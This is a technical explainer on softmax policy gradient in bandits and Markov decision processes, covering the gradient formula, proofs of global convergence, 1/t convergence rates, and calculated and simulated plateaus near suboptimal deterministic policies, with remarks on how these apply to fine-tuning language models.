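# Softmax policy gradient: global convergence, slow rates and plateaus near deterministic policies

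## Softmax policies and the gradient that trains them

Softmax policy gradient is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. The system's policy gives every available action a probability. Each action has a real number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the logits a little in the direction that raises expected reward. Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, an early policy gradient method, in 1992, and people now use its descendants to fine-tune large language models. In an idealised setting, softmax policy gradient provably reaches the best policy, although it can stall for a very long time on the way. Both facts follow from one short formula that can be derived with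 ordinary calculus.

### The bandit and the softmax

The simplest setting is the bandit, as described in *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems* (Walton, 2020). A bandit has a finite set of actions, or arms, and each arm a has a fixed mean reward r(a). The learner sees only the reward of the arm it has just picked, and it should eventually pick the arm with the highest mean. The reward gap, Δ, is the difference in mean reward between the best arm and the second best.

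A softmax policy with logits θ(a) picks arm a with probability

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b)), where the sum runs over all arms b.

The exponentials are positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only differences between logits matter, because π(a)/π(b) = exp(θ(a) − θ(b)). Equal logits give equal probabilities, and a lead of 4.6 makes one arm about a hundred times as likely as another. Logits can take any real value, so the policy is still a valid distribution after a gradient step. If the algorithm adjusted the probabilities directly, a step might push one of them below zero, and the algorithm would have to project the result back onto the set of valid distributions. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prefer the softmax in practice for this reason.

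### Deriving the gradient

Write r̄ for the mean reward under the current policy, Σ π(b) r(b). This is the quantity that training should raise, so the task is to find its derivative with respect to one logit, θ(a). Start from the logarithm of the softmax:

log π(b) = θ(b) − log Σ exp(θ(c)).

Its derivative with respect to θ(a) is 1 − π(a) when b is the arm a itself, and −π(a) when b is any other arm. Multiplying by π(b) turns this into the derivative of π(b). Weight each of these derivatives by r(b), add them up, and the result is

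∂r̄/∂θ(a) = π(a) r(a) − π(a) Σ π(b) r(b) = π(a) (r(a) − r̄).

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) build their analysis of bandits on this expression in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. The bracket is the arm's advantage, so the arm's logit rises when the arm is better than the current average and falls when it is worse. The factor π(a) scales the change, so the logit of an excellent arm barely moves if the policy almost never picks it, even though the gradient is exact and has no sampling noise.

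The advantages average to zero under the policy, so the changes to the logits cancel and the sum of the logits stays fixed. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* derives the same invariance for updates from a single sampled action. The invariance is useful for checking hand calculations.

### One step by hand

Mei and colleagues give an example with three arms whose mean rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. If all logits start at zero, the mean reward is initially 2/3. One update with a step size of 0.4 runs as follows.

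| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability before | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Advantage | 0.333 | 0.233 | −0.567 |
| Gradient (probability × advantage) | 0.111 | 0.078 | −0.189 |
| Logit after the step | 0.044 | 0.031 | −0.076 |
| Probability after | 0.348 | 0.343 | 0.309 |

The mean reward rises from 0.667 to 0.688, and nearly all of the gain comes from lowering the probability of arm 3. The two good arms still have nearly equal probabilities because their advantages differ by only 0.1, the gap between their rewards.

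### Gradient flow

Replace the single step of 0.4 by two steps of 0.2, and the mean reward ends at 0.6877 where it ended at 0.6879 before. Keep halving the step and the path settles onto a smooth curve, the gradient flow, on which each logit obeys

dθ(a)/dt = π(a) (r(a) − r̄).

Theorists like this form because differential equations are easier to solve than long recursions. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) justifies it for language models on the grounds that fine-tuning usually uses small learning rates.

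*Learning Gradient Flow* (2026) equates k steps of size η with a time t = kη in the flow, so a time t corresponds to about t/η iterations. For example, a flow time of 1,000 corresponds to roughly 2,500 iterations at a step size of 0.4 and 100,000 at 0.01.

Gradient ascent is Euler's method for solving the flow equation. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) gives the classical result that, under mild smoothness and over a fixed stretch of time, the gap between the two paths is of the order of the step size. For least-squares regression, the explicit bound in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) grows exponentially with the elapsed time, so it is useless for long enough runs. In practice, the paths seem to stay closer than the bounds guarantee. In experiments on small networks that classify handwritten digits, *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization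 of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that shrinking a conventional step size changed the trajectory only slightly, although that step was many orders of magnitude larger than the theory allowed. Still, a flow calculation that predicts a very long wait is worth checking with a separate proof or simulation in discrete steps.

### Why every corner looks flat

The possible policies for three arms form a triangle, with a deterministic policy at each vertex. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call these vertices corners, a convenient term for any number of arms.

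No finite logits can put the policy at a corner, where one arm has probability 1, because exponentials are never zero. With two arms, a logit lead of 4.6 gives the favoured arm a probability of 0.99, and a lead of 13.8 gives it 0.999999. When one arm is strictly the best, the best policy is to pick it every time, so gradient ascent can approach that policy but never reach it.

Near a corner, every component of the gradient is close to zero. Each neglected arm has a tiny component because its π(a) is tiny. The favoured arm has π(a) close to 1, but the mean reward is then almost equal to its own reward, so its advantage is close to zero. This happens whether or not the favoured arm is a good one. The numbers for the three-armed example, with the remaining 2% split equally, confirm this.

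| Policy | Mean reward | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.667 | 0.233 |
| 98% on arm 1 (best) | 0.990 | 0.013 |
| 98% on arm 2 | 0.893 | 0.011 |
| 98% on arm 3 (worst) | 0.117 | 0.020 |

The gradient has a smaller norm near the policy that always chooses the second-best arm than near the one that always chooses the best arm. A rule that stopped training once the gradient became small could therefore stop near either policy.

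Such a rule is sound for concave functions, which flatten out only at their maximum. Expected reward is not concave in the logits. With two arms whose rewards are 1 and 0, it equals 1/(1 + exp(−x)), where x is the better arm's logit minus the other's. This is an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. At x = −10, the expected reward and the slope are both about 0.000045.

The gradient can also be small when the policy is not nearly deterministic. Mei and colleagues give an example with three arms, whose rewards are 5, 4 and 4, and a policy that splits most of its probability almost evenly between the two worse arms. If the best arm has probability 0.002, the gradient's norm is below 0.003, even though the policy's expected reward is 0.998 below the best reward.

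At finite logits, the gradient component for the best arm is strictly positive unless all rewards are equal, so in a bandit the gradient is never zero at a suboptimal policy. The best arm's logit therefore always rises, but its probability falls whenever that logit rises more slowly than the average movement of all the logits, weighted by the policy. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.09, the best arm's logit rises at a rate of about 0.002 against a weighted average of about 0.052, so the best arm loses probability even as the mean reward improves. Inspecting the formula does not settle whether the logits could diverge to infinity with the policy approaching a suboptimal deterministic one, so global convergence, meaning convergence to the best policy from any starting point, needs a proof.

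### Two speeds of convergence

Results about this method usually bound the error after t steps, where the error is the best achievable expected reward minus the current expected reward. Two kinds of bound are common.

An error that falls like 1/t is at most C/t for some constant C. With C = 1, this bound is 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.0001 after 10,000, so each further decimal place multiplies the total number of steps by ten. Linear convergence means that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. If the factor is 0.9, each further decimal place takes about 22 more steps, and an error that starts at 1 reaches one in a million after 132 steps, compared with a million steps for 1/t. The name comes from the straight line that such an error traces on a logarithmic plot. *Acceleration Methods* (d'Aspremont, Scieur and Taylor, 2021) gives the standard example of gradient descent on a quadratic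 bowl whose steepest direction curves κ times as strongly as its shallowest. With the best fixed step size, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), which is 0.9 when κ is 19.

The constant in a convergence bound matters as much as the rate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error can never exceed 1, so a bound of C/t with C equal to one million gives no information for the first million steps. A method with a good convergence rate can still make almost no progress within any realistic number of training steps.

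### Decisions in sequence

Most problems involve more than one decision, and an action affects which choices come next. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities for the next state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.35.

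The value V(s) of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards under the current policy. Q(s, a) is the same sum when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better a is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. A tabular softmax policy has its own logit θ(s, a) for every pair of state and action, and shares nothing between pairs. Its gradient, as Agarwal and colleagues and Mei and colleagues both give it, is

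∂V/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) π(a|s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Here V is the value averaged over starting states, and d(s) is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state s. With a single state and γ = 0, the formula reduces to the bandit formula. The new factor d(s) slows learning in states that the policy rarely reaches.

In sequential problems, the gradient can also vanish when the policy is far from deterministic. Agarwal and colleagues consider a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end, and in each state one of four actions leads forward. If the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 in every state, then for H = 600 their bound puts the gradient below 10^−71, while the policy's value is at least 75 below the best. They state the result for policies whose parameters are the probabilities themselves, but the extra factor π(a|s) in the softmax gradient does not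 remove the problem.

### A language model as a policy

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, a neural network computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a softmax turns these logits into a probability distribution, and the model samples the next token from it. The probability of a whole response is the product of the softmax probabilities of its tokens.

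Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe the corresponding decision process. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus all tokens so far. The action is the next token, and the transition appends it to the prefix. There is no discounting, and the only reward arrives when the response ends, so the visit factor becomes the probability of reaching the prefix. If every prefix had its own table of logits, the gradient for a token's logit would be the product of the prefix's probability, the token's probability given that prefix, and the token's advantage. For example, if a token raises the expected final reward by 0.5 but has probability 0.001 after a prefix that comes up once in a hundred attempts, its logit gets a gradient of 0.000005.

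*CPGD* (2025) describes both the token-level process and a coarser, response-level one, in which the complete response is a single action and the episode ends after one step. Each prompt is then a bandit whose arms are all possible responses. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) use a still coarser description in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They treat a model as a mixture of a few fixed behaviours with softmax weights and apply gradient flow to the logits of those weights. The bandit formula is the same in each case, but a corner can mean near-certainty about one token, one response or one overall behaviour, depending on the description.

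The tabular policy is an idealisation, because no one could store the table. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of 100 tokens. Practitioners instead replace the table entry θ(s, a) with the output of a neural network, as Cen and Chi (2023) note in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*. All states then share parameters, so an update that helps after one prefix also changes the logits after many others. This sharing may help, by applying what the model has learned to prefixes it has never visited, or it may hurt. Mei and Osband construct an exact counterexample in which a mechanism for leaving corners, proved for tables, fails once states share parameters.

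Exact gradients are also impractical to compute, because they require a sum over all possible responses. Training instead samples a few responses per prompt, subtracts a baseline such as the group's average reward, and often has to correct for slight differences between the policy that generated the responses and the one being trained. Han and Hu describe how practitioners clip the correction ratios, which keeps the estimate stable but introduces some bias.

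The objective also changes, because Razin and colleagues include the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With this penalty, the optimum gives some probability to every response the starting model could produce, so it no longer lies at a corner.

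## Proofs that exact gradients reach the best policy

Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients converges to the best policy, both for bandits and for Markov decision processes. The policy therefore cannot settle on a worse action as the logits diverge. The following year, Mei and colleagues proved that the error falls like 1/t, multiplied by a constant that depends on how improbable the best action becomes during training.

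### Ruling out a suboptimal limit

Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient converges to the best achievable value in every state, whatever the initial logits. Their theorem covers finite decision processes with rewards between 0 and 1, a tabular softmax policy and exact gradients. It requires a step size of at most (1 − γ)³/8, which is 0.000125 for γ = 0.9, and a starting distribution that gives every state positive probability.

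The usual proof that exact gradient ascent reaches the best policy shows that a small gradient implies a small error. This works if the parameters are the action probabilities and the policy visits the relevant states often enough. But with a softmax, every gradient component has an extra factor π(a|s). The gradient with respect to the logits can therefore go to zero while the gradient with respect to the probabilities stays large, so a proof has to follow the whole path of training.

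Agarwal and colleagues first show that no update lowers the value of any state. If the advantages under the current policy are held fixed, the update in each state is a gradient step on their average, weighted by the action probabilities. This average is zero before the step, and a small enough step cannot lower it. By the performance difference lemma, the gain in value from an update is proportional to the average of the old advantages over the states and actions that the new policy visits. That average is therefore not negative, so values never fall. Since they also cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), they converge.

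Suppose the policy's values converge to less than the optimal values. Then in some state, some action still has a positive advantage in the limit. The gradient goes to zero, so the probability of that action must also go to zero, which requires some logit in that state to diverge. The rest of the proof derives a contradiction from this divergence.

The contradiction is short to derive for gradient flow on a bandit with distinct rewards. Suppose the mean reward r̄ increases to a limit L below the best reward. Every arm whose reward differs from L loses all its probability, so the policy approaches always choosing the single arm i with r(i) = L. The best arm's logit rises throughout because its advantage is positive, so arm i can take all the probability only if its own logit goes to infinity. The sum of the logits is fixed and the logits of all arms better than i also rise, so the logit of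 at least one arm worse than i must go to minus infinity.

In fact, θ(b) tends to −∞ for every worse arm b. The quantity exp(−θ(b)) grows at the rate (r̄ − r(b))/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(θ) over all arms. These rates differ between the worse arms only by bounded factors, so if exp(−θ(b)) diverges for one worse arm, it diverges for all of them. The worse arms eventually have negligible probability compared with the best arm. The mean reward is then essentially an average of r(i) and higher rewards, so it exceeds L. But the mean reward rises to its limit L and cannot exceed it, so the assumption was false.

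The same reasoning explains how training leaves a near-deterministic policy that favours a suboptimal arm i. The logit of arm i rises as long as r(i) is above the policy's mean reward. Once arms with lower rewards have lost enough probability, the mean exceeds r(i) and the advantage of arm i becomes negative.

The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that this time can grow exponentially with quantities such as the number of states.

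### From a single gradient component to a rate

Mei and colleagues obtain their rate for bandits with a step size of 2/5 and check that the asymptotic theorem still holds at that value. The proof of the rate combines a limit on how sharply expected reward can curve with a lower bound on the size of the gradient.

Expected reward is not concave in the logits, but it is 5/2-smooth when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so its second derivative in any direction has absolute value at most 5/2. A gradient step of size η therefore raises expected reward by at least (η − 5η²/4) times the squared length of the gradient. This factor is largest at η = 2/5, where it equals 1/5. In the earlier hand calculation, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and a uniform start, the gradient had length 0.233, so the guaranteed gain was 0.011, compared with an actual gain of 0.021.

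The bound on the gradient belongs to a family named after the mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz, in which the length of the gradient limits the distance from the best value. Write a* for the best arm, and δ for the error r(a*) − r̄. A vector is at least as long as any one of its components, and the component for the best arm is π(a*)(r(a*) − r̄). Hence

length of the gradient ≥ π(a*) δ.

Mei and colleagues call the inequality non-uniform because its factor π(a*) changes with the policy, and no fixed constant can replace it. In their example with rewards of 5, 4 and 4, where the best arm has probability 0.002, the inequality gives a lower bound of 0.0020 on the gradient's length, which is actually 0.0024.

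Now let c be the trajectory constant, meaning the lowest probability that the best arm has at any time in training. The two facts together give

δ(t+1) ≤ δ(t) − (c²/5) δ(t)².

The error thus falls by an amount proportional to its own square. Taking reciprocals shows that 1/δ grows by at least c²/5 per step, and since 1/δ is at least 1 at the start,

δ(t) ≤ 5/(c² t).

The paper's main theorem for bandits states this bound as 1/(c² t), without the 5, but its proof uses the lemma that includes the 5. The smaller constant fails for a bandit with two arms, with rewards of 1 and 0, when the policy starts with probability 0.95 on the better arm. That probability only rises, so c = 0.95. After 300 steps the error is about 0.0039, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.0037.

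If several arms tie for the best reward, their total probability replaces π(a*), and the inequality is weaker by a factor of the square root of the number of tied arms.

### Why the trajectory constant is positive

The bound would be useless if the best arm's probability could approach zero. Mei and colleagues rule this out by finding a region of policies that training never leaves and where the best arm's probability never falls.

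The region consists of the policies for which the best arm has the largest gradient component. Its logit then rises at least as much as every other logit, so its probability cannot fall. To see that training stays in the region, compare the best arm with another arm a that is currently more likely. The best arm has the larger component exactly when

r(a*) − r(a) ≥ (1 − π(a*)/π(a)) (r(a*) − r̄).

The left side is fixed. A step inside the region cannot lower the ratio π(a*)/π(a) or r̄, so neither factor on the right can grow, and the condition still holds after the step. If the best arm is at least as likely as a, the condition holds automatically, and it continues to hold because the best arm's logit gains at least as much as a's.

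The region contains every policy that gives the best arm a probability of at least (K − Δ)/(K + Δ), where K is the number of arms and Δ is the reward gap. For three arms and a gap of 0.1, this is about 0.94. The asymptotic theorem guarantees that the best arm's probability goes to 1, so training enters the region after finitely many steps. The probability is positive at each of those steps, so its minimum over them is also positive.

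The threshold of 0.94 is much stricter than necessary. Mei and colleagues show that with three arms, numbered from highest to lowest reward, the best arm's probability will not fall any further if its ratio to the worst arm's probability is at least (r(2) − r(3)) / (2(r(1) − r(2))). With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the required ratio is 4. A policy with 4% on the best arm, 95% on the second and 1% on the third meets this condition, although it is close to a suboptimal corner and training from there may still be slow.

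### Starting from the uniform policy

If all arms start with equal probability, the policy is in the region from the first step. The best arm's probability never falls below its initial value, so c = 1/K and the bound becomes

δ(t) ≤ 5K²/t.

With ten arms and a target error of 0.01, the upper bound is 5 × 100 / 0.01 = 50,000 steps. It holds for every set of ten rewards between 0 and 1 with a single best arm, so it is a poor prediction for any particular set. If one arm is worth 1 and the other nine are worth 0, the exact solution of the flow equation reaches an error of 0.01 after the equivalent of about 270 steps. If the other nine are worth 0.9, it takes about 600 steps.

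The bound is even less informative when the arms are a language model's possible responses. With 10^500 responses, 5K² is 5 × 10^1000. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, which gives sensible responses far more probability than 1/K, but the guarantee for a uniform start does not apply to it.

### The theorem for decision processes

The argument carries over to many states, with more factors. Mei and colleagues again keep only one gradient component per state, the one for the best action there, and arrive at

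length of the gradient ≥ (lowest probability of a best action in any state) × δ / (√S × mismatch).

S is the number of states. The mismatch is the largest ratio, over all states, of the share of discounted time the best policy spends in a state to the share the current policy spends there. If the best policy often visits a state that the current policy rarely visits, the mismatch is large and the gradient can be tiny.

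Let μ be the distribution from which training draws its starting states. Write M for the largest ratio between the best policy's share of time in a state and that state's probability under μ, and B for 1 divided by the smallest probability under μ. With a step size of (1 − γ)³/8, the error satisfies

δ(t) ≤ 16 S M² B / (c² (1 − γ)^6 t),

where c is now the lowest probability that the best action has in any state at any time. The table splits the bound into its parts for a small case with ten states, γ = 0.9, uniform starting states, c = 0.1 and the most favourable mismatch, M = 1.

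| Factor | Reason for it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 16/(1 − γ)³ | The value function can curve sharply, so steps must be small | 16,000 |
| S | The proof combines one gradient component from each state | 10 |
| 1/c² | Each component is proportional to the best action's probability | 100 |
| M²/(1 − γ)² | The current policy may neglect states that the best policy uses | 100 |
| B/(1 − γ) | The bound covers every choice of starting states, not only μ | 100 |

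The product is 1.6 × 10^11, so the bound guarantees an error of at most 1 only after 160 billion steps. Values in this example cannot exceed 10. The theorem shows that the error eventually falls like 1/t, but it gives little information about training runs of realistic length, even on a very small problem.

### Starting in every state

Both convergence theorems for decision processes assume that μ gives every state a positive probability, an assumption Mei and colleagues call sufficient exploration. The share of time spent in state s, d(s), is then always at least (1 − γ)μ(s), so the gradient in a state cannot vanish merely because the policy has stopped visiting it.

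Agarwal and colleagues asked whether convergence to the best policy requires training to start in every state with positive probability, and Mei and colleagues showed with a counterexample that it does. Their example consists of several separate bandits, one per state, in which every action leads back to the same state. If training never starts in one of these states, the gradient for its logits is zero and they keep their initial values, so the policy converges but is not optimal in that state.

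This shows that the theorem cannot simply drop the assumption, but the failure is mild because the policy is bad only in a state that training can never reach. Its average value over the starting states used in training still converges to the best possible. The harder case is a state that has zero probability at the start but that the policy can reach through its actions. Mei and colleagues left the question open for unichain processes, in which every policy ends up in a single recurring set of states.

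Language models fall into this harder case. Fine-tuning starts from prompts, so a partial response has a starting probability of zero, and the model reaches it only by generating its tokens. The assumption therefore fails for the token-level process, and B is infinite. It also fails for the earlier example of a long chain with a reward at the far end, because every episode starts in the same state. The bandit theorem does apply if we treat each complete response as an arm, but the number of arms is then enormous.

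### Why the final approach is slow

An upper bound alone might reflect a weak proof. Mei and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound as well: in any bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 and a reward gap Δ, and with any step sizes up to 1, the error is eventually at least

Δ²/(6t).

The proof reverses the earlier inequality by bounding the gradient from above in terms of the error δ. The gradient component for the best arm is at most δ. Together, the other components have length at most the total probability of the other arms, which is at most δ/Δ because each unit of probability on a worse arm lowers expected reward by at least Δ. The gradient's length is therefore at most √2 δ/Δ, so the improvement per step is at most of order δ². This means 1/δ can grow by no more than a roughly constant amount per step, so the error shrinks no faster than order 1/t.

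Two arms with rewards of 1 and 0 illustrate the effect. The gap between their logits must grow by about 2.3 to raise the better arm's probability from 99% to 99.9%, and by the same amount again to reach 99.99%. But the gap grows at a rate proportional to the worse arm's probability, which falls tenfold each time. At a step size of 2/5, a policy that starts at even odds reaches 99% after about 135 steps, 99.9% after about 1,270 and 99.99% after about 12,500, so starting at 99% would save only about 135 steps.

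Mei and colleagues prove a similar lower bound, (1 − γ)^5 Δ²/(12t), for decision processes, where Δ is now the smallest gap in long-run value between the best action and any other. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) combines the upper and lower bounds to show that the error falls at exactly the order of 1/t.

However, the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. For ten arms, a reward gap of 0.1 and a uniform start, the upper bound is 500/t and the lower bound is about 0.0017/t, a ratio of about 300,000. Mei and colleagues left closing the distance between the bounds as an open problem.

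In practice, the slow final approach to the best policy matters less than a plateau near a worse action. The policy is already nearly optimal by then, so it loses little reward, and changes to the objective or the update can make convergence linear. During a plateau, the policy can miss a large part of the achievable reward, and the upper bound accounts for the plateau's length only through c.

### What determines the trajectory constant

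The trajectory constant c cannot exceed the best action's initial probability. If a model initially gives the best response a probability of one in a thousand, then c is at most 0.001, and the bound 5/(c² t) is uninformative for at least the first five million steps.

When the initial mean reward r̄ exceeds the second-best arm's reward r(2), c has an explicit lower bound. The mean reward never falls, so the best arm must always keep enough probability to hold the mean at r̄ or above, which gives c ≥ (r̄ − r(2))/Δ. If a single correct response has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, the mean reward equals the probability of the correct response. With exact gradients that probability never falls, so c is its initial value. For a language model with a separate table of logits for each prompt, right-or-wrong rewards would thus make training slow on hard prompts, but the correct response would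 not become rarer.

Graded rewards don't offer this protection, because a mediocre response with a high initial probability can gain at the expense of the best one. The constant c can then fall far below the best response's initial probability. The proof that c is positive shows only that this decline ends after a finite number of steps. It gives no useful general limit on that number because it relies on the asymptotic theorem, which gives no convergence rate. Someone who simulates a run can record the lowest probability so far and then evaluate the bound, but generally can't evaluate it in advance. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence of c on the problem and the starting point is difficult to characterize with more than three arms. Cen and Chi note in their review that the constant can be "rather small", in which case the 1/t guarantee allows an excessively large number of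 iterations.

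## Plateaus in small bandits, calculated and simulated

The convergence theorems don't determine how long a plateau lasts, because their constant c depends on the whole path of training. With two or three arms, one can calculate the length directly by solving the flow equation. The length rises steeply as the initial probability of the best action falls, and a third action that is worse than both others can make the plateau many times longer.

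### Two actions

Let p be the probability of the better of two actions, whose rewards differ by Δ. The better action has advantage (1 − p)Δ and the worse one −pΔ. Multiplying each by its probability shows that the two logits move apart, each at the rate p(1 − p)Δ, so the difference between them grows at 2Δp(1 − p). A change in this difference changes p by a further factor of p(1 − p), which gives

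dp/dt = 2Δ p² (1 − p)².

A rare action therefore suffers twice. Its logit gets a gradient proportional to p, and a given rise in the logit adds only an amount proportional to p to its probability. Separating the variables and integrating gives the time from an initial probability p₀ to even odds:

T = (1/2Δ) [ (1 − 2p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₀)) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) ].

For small p₀, this is close to 1/(2Δp₀). The table lists times for a gap of Δ = 1, and they are all ten times longer for Δ = 0.1.

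| Initial probability of the better action | Logit deficit | Flow time to even odds | Iterations at step size 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 54 | 135 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 506 | 1,270 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 5,009 | 12,500 |

From p₀ = 0.001, the probability only doubles to 0.002 in the first half of the 506 units, and it is still about 0.005 after 400 units. The later rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes 13 units, so a plot of expected reward looks like a flat line followed by a jump.

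Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the equation unchanged, so the final approach to the best policy mirrors the plateau. When p is close to 1, 1 − p falls at a rate of about 2Δ(1 − p)², so it is about 1/(2Δt) at time t. The error is Δ(1 − p), or about 1/(2t), which matches the 1/t decay that Mei and colleagues proved for bandits in general.

The two halves are equally long, but the learner forgoes far more reward on the plateau. With Δ = 1 and a start at 0.001, the total forgone is about 502 units over the plateau and about 4 over the matching stretch of the tail.

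### How a worse action prolongs the plateau

With two actions, the better one's probability never falls, but with three actions the best one's probability can. Let the rewards be r(1) > r(2) > r(3), with gaps Δ₁₂ = r(1) − r(2) and Δ₂₃ = r(2) − r(3), and suppose the policy puts almost all its probability on action 2. The mean reward is then r(2) + Δ₁₂π(1) − Δ₂₃π(3), so the advantage of action 2 is Δ₂₃π(3) − Δ₁₂π(1).

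This advantage is positive when the worst action pulls the mean below r(2). It may be tiny, but action 2 has a probability close to 1, so its logit moves at nearly the full rate, while the best action's logit barely moves. The log-probability of an action changes at the rate of its own logit minus the policy-weighted average rate, which near this corner is almost exactly the rate of action 2's logit. Hence

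d log π(1)/dt ≈ 2Δ₁₂π(1) − Δ₂₃π(3),

d log π(3)/dt ≈ Δ₁₂π(1) − 2Δ₂₃π(3).

The best action loses probability as long as π(1)/π(3) is below Δ₂₃/(2Δ₁₂). Mei and colleagues found the same ratio for three arms. Mei and Osband call the mechanism self-trapping. *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) maps all policies for rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.2, and shows the region near the middle action's corner where the best action's probability falls.

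The decline ends because the worst action's probability falls faster than the best action's. While π(1) is too small to affect the equations, log π(3) falls twice as fast as log π(1), so when π(3) drops by a factor of a hundred, π(1) drops by a factor of ten. Eventually the ratio π(1)/π(3) passes the threshold and π(1) starts to rise, but from a lower value than it had at the start.

The same calculation works for more arms. Near the corner of an action j, every action contributes to the growth of log π(1) in proportion to its probability and to the difference between its reward and r(j). Actions better than j (which Mei and Osband call allies) contribute positively, and actions worse than j (harmful arms) contribute negatively. But if an ally is more probable than the best action when the policy leaves j's corner, the policy may go to the ally's corner and stall there.

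### The escape time with three actions

The two near-corner equations also give an escape time. The formula below is a new calculation, not a published theorem, and it uses two approximations. It drops terms that are smaller by a factor of about 1 − π(2), and it applies the near-corner equations up to the moment of escape, when they no longer hold. The resulting error is small because the final stretch before escape takes up very little of the total time.

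Let z be the ratio π(1)/π(3). Subtracting one equation from the other shows that log z grows at the rate Δ₁₂π(1) + Δ₂₃π(3), which is always positive, so z can serve as the clock in place of t. Dividing the equation for log π(1) by this rate gives

d log π(1)/d log z = (2Δ₁₂z − Δ₂₃) / (Δ₁₂z + Δ₂₃).

The solution is π(1) = C(Δ₁₂z + Δ₂₃)³/z, where the starting policy fixes the constant C. Putting this back into the equation for z and integrating from the initial ratio to infinity gives

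T ≈ 1/(2Δ₁₂π₀(1)) + Δ₂₃π₀(3)/(6Δ₁₂²π₀(1)²).

The term 1/(2Δ₁₂π₀(1)) is the two-action escape time for a small initial probability. The rest is the delay that the worst action adds. When π₀(1)/π₀(3) is far below Δ₂₃/(3Δ₁₂), this delay makes up nearly all of the escape time. It grows with the inverse square of both the reward gap and the best action's initial probability.

With initial logits of −1, 5 and 1, the softmax gives the three actions probabilities of 0.0024, 0.980 and 0.018. If their rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, the delay is about 46,000 units of flow time. Without the third action, the delay is only about 2,000 units, although the best action starts with almost the same probability.

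The flow can be solved exactly, which provides a check on this estimate. As in the convergence proof, exp(−θ(a)) changes at the rate (r̄ − r(a))/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(θ) over all actions. If time is rescaled so that each new unit lasts Z original units, the differences between the three values of exp(−θ(a)) change at constant rates. The product of the three values stays fixed because the sum of the logits does. A cubic equation then gives the policy at each moment, and a single integral gives the elapsed time in the original units. For this start, actions 1 and 2 become equally likely after about 46,500 units. The approximate formula with both parts gives 47,700.

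| Flow time | π(1) | π(2) | π(3) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0024 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.884 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.999 | 0.0006 | 0.8996 |
| 12,000 | 0.00024 | 0.9997 | 0.00005 | 0.89998 |
| 44,200 | 0.0024 | 0.998 | 0.00004 | 0.9002 |
| 46,500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | 0.95 |

The mean reward quickly reaches 0.9 and then barely changes for more than 40,000 time units. During the first quarter of this plateau, the probability of the best action falls by a factor of ten, even as the mean reward improves. It returns to its initial value only after 95% of the plateau has passed.

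The lowest point in the table, 0.00024, is the trajectory constant c. Deep in the trap, combining the path and escape-time formulas gives T ≈ 9/(8Δ₁₂c), compared with 1/(2Δc) for two actions. Both escape times are proportional to 1/c, whereas the general upper bound on the error, 5/(c²t), is proportional to 1/c². With a step size of 0.4, the policy in this example escapes after about 116,000 iterations, but the bound stays above 1 for the first 85 million.

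### Published simulations

Mei and colleagues simulated the bandit with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 from two starting policies, both with 94% of the probability on the worst arm. One gave the best arm 5% and the middle arm 1%, and training got close to the best policy after 100 iterations at a step size of 0.4. The other swapped these two probabilities, and training took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from the policy that always picks the middle arm.

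The worst arm's corner causes little of this delay. The best and middle arms have large advantages there, 0.85 and 0.75 in the slow run, so the policy leaves within a few dozen iterations. But the middle arm is five times as likely as the best arm, so its logit initially rises more than four times as fast, and it gains nearly all the probability that the worst arm loses. In the exact solution, the best arm's probability then falls to a minimum of about 0.004 and catches up with the middle arm's after about 7,600 iterations, which agrees well with the simulation.

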